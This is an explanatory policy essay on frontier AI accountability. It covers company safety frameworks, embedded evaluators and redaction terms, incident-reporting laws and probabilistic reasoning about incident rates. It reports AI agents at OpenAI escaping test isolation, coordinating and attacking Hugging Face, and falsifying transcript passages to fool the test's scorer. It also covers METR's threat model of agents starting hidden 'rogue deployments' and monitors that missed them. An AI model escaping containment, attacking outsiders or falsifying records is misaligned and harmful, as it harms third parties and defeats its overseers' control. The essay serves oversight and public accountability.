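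Neither study can establish whether a company followed its rules for a particular release. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from what it writes. The institute used public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. In such ratings, a careful company with a thin framework could score lower than a company that ignored an excellent one, at least until somebody found out. The ratings are more useful for comparing companies' promises and noticing when a company weakens its own.

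### Rules that a company can rewrite

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Under OpenAI's framework, the leaders who approve releases also decide on changes to the rules. They can act without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse their decisions. An executive who wants to launch a model can therefore help remove a rule blocking it. SB 53 allows the company to justify a material change after making it.

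Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies have also stretched or ignored rules they left in place. xAI committed in its framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this is the view of a group that makes such accusations. But the xAI case needs much less interpretation than the OpenAI disputes, because xAI's rule set a numerical limit.

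A company can also choose which of its promises the law will enforce. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with it and kept its detailed scaling policy voluntary. OpenAI has two frameworks with different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework's threshold is much lower, close to California's definition of catastrophic risk. The legal status of these promises can be confusing. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July called the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary.

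Loose promises may still be better than none. Without the framework, Midas would have had no text to compare with OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI would have had less reason to admit that its monitoring fell short. Like the Carnegie authors, the policy writer Dean Ball sees the flexibility of SB 53 as arguably a strength. Strict rules can also distort the tests that trigger them, because a company that would have to stop work after a bad result has an obvious reason to hope for a different one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it.

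The case for loose promises is weaker if people rely on them. Readers who see the words "halt further development" may believe that the company has a working way to do so. Audits would not correct this impression, since Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass one on its thinner framework. Gallagher prefers the accounting model, in which an independent board writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies cannot choose their own rules. No such body exists for AI. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it.

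A smaller change would deal with disputes like the one in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. Regulators could read an ambiguous term in a safety framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Before the launch, OpenAI would then have had to put the misalignment safeguards in place, prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, or openly change the rule. Some companies would respond by promising less, so the law would also have to set minimum commitments.

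## What can evaluators with confidential access tell everyone else?

Public evidence could not settle either dispute about OpenAI's rules. Developers will keep much of the remaining evidence confidential, but they can show it to a third-party evaluator, who studies it and publishes a report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way for the company to answer publicly for its decisions without publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive information.

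Readers have to trust the evaluator about things they cannot check. How much they should trust it depends partly on its agreement with the company, which can control what the evaluator sees and publishes.

### What an agreement covers

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch the dangers of internal use, and miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as monitors that do not cover every use of a model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Some evaluators therefore want to be "embedded", working inside the company with access like an employee's.

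Transluce, one of the four evaluators that OpenAI took on in November 2026, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

- **Scope.** Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- **Access.** Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
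- **Time.** The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December.
- **Payment.** Transluce takes none, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.
- **Staff.** OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
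- **Delay.** OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days to publish a security flaw in a public system after telling the developer, but a binding agreement can override this.
- **Openness about limits.** Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and may say whether redactions affected its conclusions.

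Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that may matter more than the redactions. If it found that such a model deceives its users, the public would not hear about it from Transluce. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee has authority over the company, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

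### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest exercise of this kind so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the technology was progressing.
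2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report about all four and sent them a draft a week before publication. The companies could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to stop it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

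An outsider who had read only system cards could hardly have reached this conclusion, because it depends on unreleased models and on how the companies monitored them. METR also thinks regular assessments of whole companies are a better way to study misalignment than assessments of single models at launch. But such assessments may come too late to inform a decision about any particular release. METR stopped collecting evidence on 16 March and published on 19 May.

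In its redaction statement, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. METR itself judged what counted as important. It admitted in a footnote that some "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were left out without a note.

According to the same footnote, METR's need for good relations with the companies affected its work. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor especially relevant.

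METR also let companies leave silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading alarming private reports, the public would have seen the same report on four companies and might have thought the industry safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers could not rule it out. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

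### When the company removes most of the evidence

METR next examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its methods. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

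METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR published some evidence for this. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

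METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists what the evaluators could and could not discuss. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. This makes the loss worse than if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, because an honest summary would then have been nearly as good as the original.

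Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That reason is stronger here than for most safety evidence, because a report on what speeds up AI research could help rivals speed up their own. Withholding the information also suits Anthropic commercially. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report or the missing information, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, but did not explain why the committee could not read the redacted material in confidence.

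Confidential access still let evaluators tell the public how much doubt a published claim had left out, which only someone who had seen both the public and private versions could judge. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. This was not false, but the private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a figure above two was plausible. Using the private figures, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought that describing the pace as about double would have informed readers better.

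Evaluators can also publish an unfavourable verdict. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. Such a finding is useful because an argument can be too weak even when its conclusion is true.

### How to read a redaction statement

A statement about what a developer redacted from a report is more informative when the developer has few other ways to control the report. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had redacted nothing from their review of its misalignment risks, but under their older terms Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review.

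Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and the company blocks four of the critical ones. The public sees six reviews, five of them favourable, and the evaluator can truthfully state in each that the company removed nothing from it. METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that Anthropic does not block critical reviews, but a rule against vetoes would be better evidence.

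The statement in METR's acceleration assessment is less comforting but more informative. Outsiders know what kinds of evidence are missing, why Anthropic removed them, and that METR saw them first. This meets Thompson's standard of second-order publicity, except that it sets no time limit on the redactions. White told the committee only that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off. Forecasts and research methods lose their commercial value as the technology advances, so Anthropic could promise to reconsider the redactions after, say, a year.

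A good statement should also mention work that the evaluator could not do. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, but it disclosed the change anyway. Readers would not otherwise have known that the check had been planned.

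### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments that METR publishes | A set topic for each assessor |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Material that OpenAI approves for each topic |
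| Time | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information |
| Veto or delay | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings | Apollo Research and Transluce can do the same |

Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives its assessors, but how much the public learns depends on more than access. METR's acceleration assessment came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

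OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations without being forced to. He thinks the programme plausibly meets a pledge companies made in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, but falls short of Altman's promise.

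The scopes do cover important questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them or their successors. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may learn least from its work.

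An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers rejected a request for two more weeks of testing. If there is no written record and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. The rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also makes internal dissent hard to report, since people often voice their doubts only in conversation.

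OpenAI is not allowed to remove evidence from Apollo's reports simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and readers will not be able to tell which of these led OpenAI to object.

### Who pays, and who can refuse access?

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports for NPR that there are many questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it relies on companies for free access to their models and for permission to return. In the acceleration assessment, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

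In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. During the acceleration assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

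These ties are a reason to examine METR's judgments closely, but METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that the ties have not silenced it. METR's lack of authority is harder to dismiss because, however honest METR is, it cannot make Anthropic answer a question or delay a launch.

A large commercial firm would depend less on personal ties, but somebody has to pay it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too big to depend on one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it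 has little to gain from finding that AI is too dangerous to use.

A public body has neither problem, but it may still need the company's permission to test a model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that the US government would become the only government to review frontier models. The public would lose out particularly while the US evaluation framework stays secret. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to evaluate models itself.

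### Do companies act on the findings?

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse because they described what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

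The researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

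The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as having given no response. Companies have reasons to be quiet, since announcing a fix reveals that there was a flaw. But outsiders cannot distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, so they cannot treat an evaluation as evidence that the company dealt with what the evaluator found.

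Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for how companies respond to evaluators' findings and how someone checks the fixes, as in the regulation of food, drugs and transport. Even a duty to reply to each serious finding within 30 days would help. The company could say that it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it, or disagreed with the finding, and the evaluator could then test that claim.

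### Should evaluators publish evidence or verdicts?

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The argument starts from the poor state of the science. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may have learned only how to do well on such tests.

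Companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. For example, an evaluator cannot confirm that a risk is "low" if nobody has agreed what "low" means or how to measure it. Cotra concludes that evaluators should spend less effort on checking claims and more on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for different ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as they could. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

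She expects three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress than company staff do, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and that METR did not publish everything even in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's redactions in November raise a harder problem, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence and Anthropic wants to prevent that. Often both can get what they want. A company can share a better way to monitor agents, which makes every company safer, without revealing a faster way to train them, which may not make anyone safer. But in a study of how fast research is accelerating, the same numbers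 can be both evidence of danger and a commercial secret.

The case for keeping verdicts confidential is that companies may then show evaluators more. Anthropic might never have shown METR its forecasts if METR had insisted on publishing them. Dario Amodei's comparison with banking supports this approach. US bank examiners can inspect a bank's records and talk to its staff, and they keep their ratings confidential. Bankers may be franker as a result, and a weak bank has time to fix its problems before frightened customers withdraw their money.

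Bank examiners can order a bank to change its practices, so customers do not have to judge the evidence themselves. METR has no such power over Anthropic and influences the company mainly by telling other people what it found. Confidential oversight can fail even when examiners have power. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time, and the public learned the details only after the collapse.

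The fear of a bank run also has no close equivalent in AI. A bad rating can weaken a bank, but publishing a finding that a model deceives its users doesn't make the model more deceptive. Confidential verdicts therefore make most sense when they go to someone who can act on them, such as a regulator that can stop a launch. An evaluator who can only advise should publish as much evidence as security allows and say which conclusions readers have to take on trust.

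### Which of the five premises do they examine?

Premise 3 is that the harm a release prevents clearly outweighs the harm it risks. Evaluators mostly study the risk. Apollo's work at OpenAI could show that a model is more dangerous than the company thought, but not how much good releasing it would do, so even a complete and honest report would leave half of the comparison open.

The Frontier Risk Report could have helped readers assess premise 1, that holding back would itself allow serious harm. A developer that makes this claim usually says that a rival would be less careful, and METR had seen confidential evidence from four rivals at the same time, which no single developer can do. But METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them, so readers cannot learn from the report which company would handle a dangerous model worst. METR could make such a comparison without revealing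 trade secrets, for instance by publishing only whether each company's monitoring covers all its internal agents, but it would risk losing the cooperation of whichever company came last.

Premise 2, that the release reduces the harm, depends on how rivals would react, which is not among the topics set for OpenAI's assessors. Premise 5, on moral limits to exposing people to risk, is mostly outside evaluators' expertise, but they could report who approved the release and whether anyone outside the company had a say.

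Embedded evaluators could add the most new information on premise 4, that no safer option would do nearly as well. Anthropic expects them to track its decisions about how to build and deploy models and to speak directly to employees. They could find out whether anyone proposed a delay or a launch limited to trusted users, how much risk staff thought this would remove, and why the leadership refused. They could publish much of this in a public report without helping an attacker or a competitor, if their agreement gave them the right to do so.

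## What do incident reports reveal about earlier decisions?

Embedded evaluators may learn why a company's leaders rejected a safer option, but they see only what the company agrees to show them. Accidents can expose facts that the company never planned to share, such as a safeguard that failed or a warning that managers ignored. Whether those facts reach outsiders depends partly on what the law requires developers to report.

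### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and causes harm.
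- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential website, which Cal OES introduces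 in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The public cannot obtain these reports through a public-records request, according to the text of the act on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The office must also produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

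New York uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore could not gain time by delaying confirmation. New York also keeps the reports confidential, and its yearly summaries begin in 2028.

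The EU's Code of Practice has the widest reporting triggers. Its safety chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a different deadline for each kind of harm and requires much more detail. The first report must cover the chain of events, the victims and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, send a final report that analyses the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. It must also report related patterns, such as data on near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents but did not).

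| Rules | Deadline | Must someone get hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, unless property damage exceeds $1 billion or a model dangerously deceives its developer |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |

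### An attack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face attack showed how much the definition matters. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a hacking test began communicating, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models or data, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

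Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only California's deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal analysis from July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but the facts then public did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In their view, the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. The category's hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack with no injuries and limited financial harm fell far short of the mass harm the act describes.

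METR's later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. But the agents were trying to fool the system that scored the test, and a court might not regard that system as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The risk condition is debatable too, since the act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision as one route to catastrophe.

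California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", as Pho reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

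An attack like this would fit the EU Code better, because the Code names cyberattacks as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach and does not require an injury. A company could still dispute whether the breach was "serious". The Code is also voluntary, and the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

A deeper problem with the state laws, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that a company has to know whether a model was deceptive, and whether the risk has grown, before it knows whether it must report. Often an investigation is needed to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced ability in a dangerous field, or shows that a safety measure failed. The company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had the situation under control.

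The narrow definition will also make California's yearly summaries hard to interpret. If the first one lists no incidents, that could mean nothing went wrong, nothing met the threshold, or companies did not report what they should have.

### Who knew what, and when?

Since no state law clearly required a report, the public learned about the attack from the victim and then from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
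|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents, as it later acknowledges |
| 11 July | The agents begin their attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| Early August | OpenAI staff give more details at a security conference |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |
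| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | The attorney general sues |

OpenAI went public ten days after the attack began, sooner than SB 53 would have required. It also disclosed more to the public than the act would have required it to report to the state. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and its investigators might have traced it to OpenAI, so keeping quiet would have been risky.

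The order of discovery is more damaging to OpenAI. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore missed an attack by hundreds of its own agents. That would have been a serious weakness even if the agents had done no harm.

The activity in May raises the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests before July. Carrying on may have been reasonable if the early signs were faint or quite different, but it is much harder to defend if staff had already seen agents leaving the test environment. An investigation of the company's decisions would have to start by establishing what staff had seen before July.

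### An investigation with limits

OpenAI did invite outside researchers in, but to study the agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing individual agents' actions and raw reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the researchers used AI agents for much of the analysis, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

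OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, its internal investigation, and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. Their redaction statement says OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

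METR admitted in a footnote, as in its report on four companies, that its need for good relationships had affected its drafting and its handling of redactions. The researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request. The second and third visits support that praise, since OpenAI used them to clear up questions about the data and fill gaps the researchers had pointed out.

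Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the researchers had done a good job but told Mission Local that they had said little about "OpenAI's organizational failures". He thought it was still an open question what the company had known and when. His criticism applies more to the terms the researchers worked under than to the researchers themselves, who stated the limits clearly. The narrow scope also helped them publish within about six weeks of the attack. But the period they covered began more than three weeks after the end of May, so readers learned a lot about why the agents attacked Hugging Face but very little about why OpenAI was still running the tests.

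### What California alleges

In the state's lawsuit over those decisions, the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them without proper oversight.

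He also alleges that the attack was one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the filing. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and that it handed over only a few dozen redacted messages under subpoena.

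The state has yet to prove these allegations in court. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. This is only a partial answer, because even if other companies' incidents show that the problem is hard to solve, they don't establish what OpenAI did about its own warning signs.

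The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance statute, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, but that act could still matter because plaintiffs can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to sue over breaches of other statutes. The state might argue, for example, that OpenAI misled the public about whether it was following its safety framework.

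The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, along with any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The lawsuit may help outsiders more by bringing out evidence, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records, and some may become public at a trial.

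### What one outcome can show

The outcome of a decision is a poor guide to whether it was sound. In a 1988 study, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge a surgeon who had recommended a risky heart operation. Participants rated the decision worse when told that the patient had died than when told that the patient had recovered, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions.

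People can make the same mistake with AI tests, judging the decision to run a test by its outcome. If a company correctly estimates that a test has a 2% chance of causing an outside breach, and has good reasons to accept that risk, about one such test in 50 will still cause a breach. A careless company that runs a test with a 10% risk will avoid a breach nine times out of ten. To tell the two companies apart, outsiders need to know what each knew beforehand, what it expected, and which precautions it rejected.

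Almost any accident looks foreseeable to someone who knows how it ended, so the state needs records made before July to support its claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A June message warning that agents were reaching the internet would be strong evidence, and so would a decision to continue without investigating the warning. Both would count against OpenAI even if the agents had never attacked anyone. But records showing that staff investigated such warnings and fixed what they found would help OpenAI, despite the attack.

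Outsiders also have to ask which decision an incident gives evidence about. One of the models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but for the test OpenAI had switched off filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The attack is therefore little evidence of whether those filters made Sol safe enough for the public. It is much better evidence about OpenAI's internal use of powerful models, which put another company at risk before one of the models had launched.

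### What a series can show

A series of incidents can test a developer's estimate of risk. Suppose a company claims that each deployment of a certain kind has a 1% chance of a serious incident, while a critic thinks the chance is 10%. After ten comparable deployments, there have been two incidents. If the deployments are independent, the chance of exactly two incidents in ten is:

45 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)⁸

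Here *p* is the chance of an incident in each deployment, and 45 is the number of ways to pick two deployments out of ten. The probability of two incidents is about 19.4% if the critic is right and about 0.42% if the company is right, so two incidents are about 47 times as likely at the critic's rate.

This should change most people's minds, though it does not prove the critic right. Assuming one of the two figures is correct, an outsider who first thought the company's figure nine times as likely as the critic's would now give the critic about an 84% chance of being right.

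A short record without incidents is weaker evidence than an incident, and does little to show that a developer's risk is low. Ten deployments without an incident are only about 2.6 times more likely if the chance of an incident is 1% per deployment than if it is 10%. Even at 10%, a developer has about a 35% chance of ten deployments without an incident.

The calculation requires the company to give a number instead of a rating such as "low", and it also requires the total number of deployments or tests. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 test runs but very rare in ten million. Anthropic gave both the number of incidents and the number of test runs for its own July incidents, which works out at about one incident in 47,000 runs.

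Incidents must also be reasonably independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together, so they are evidence of one large failure, not 700 separate ones. If a company fixes the cause after each incident, its older incidents are weaker evidence about its next deployment. Critics would then have to ask whether the fixes worked, and a repeat of the same failure would be especially informative.

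### The incidents nobody hears about

If the state's figures are right, OpenAI published about a third of the incidents it knew of. Selective publication on that scale can reverse outsiders' conclusions. For example, if a company has six incidents in 60 comparable deployments but publishes only two, outsiders would calculate a rate of one in 30 when the actual rate is one in 10.

| What outsiders see | Apparent incident rate | Which rate fits better? |
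|---|---|---|
| All six incidents | 10% | 10%, by a factor of about 5,800 |
| Only two of the six | 3.3% | 1%, by a factor of about 2.5 |

The full record of incidents would make the company's claim of a 1% risk almost impossible to believe, but if only a third of them are published, that claim looks more plausible than the critic's. Outsiders could multiply the published count by three if they knew the share, but they usually don't know how much a company has left out.

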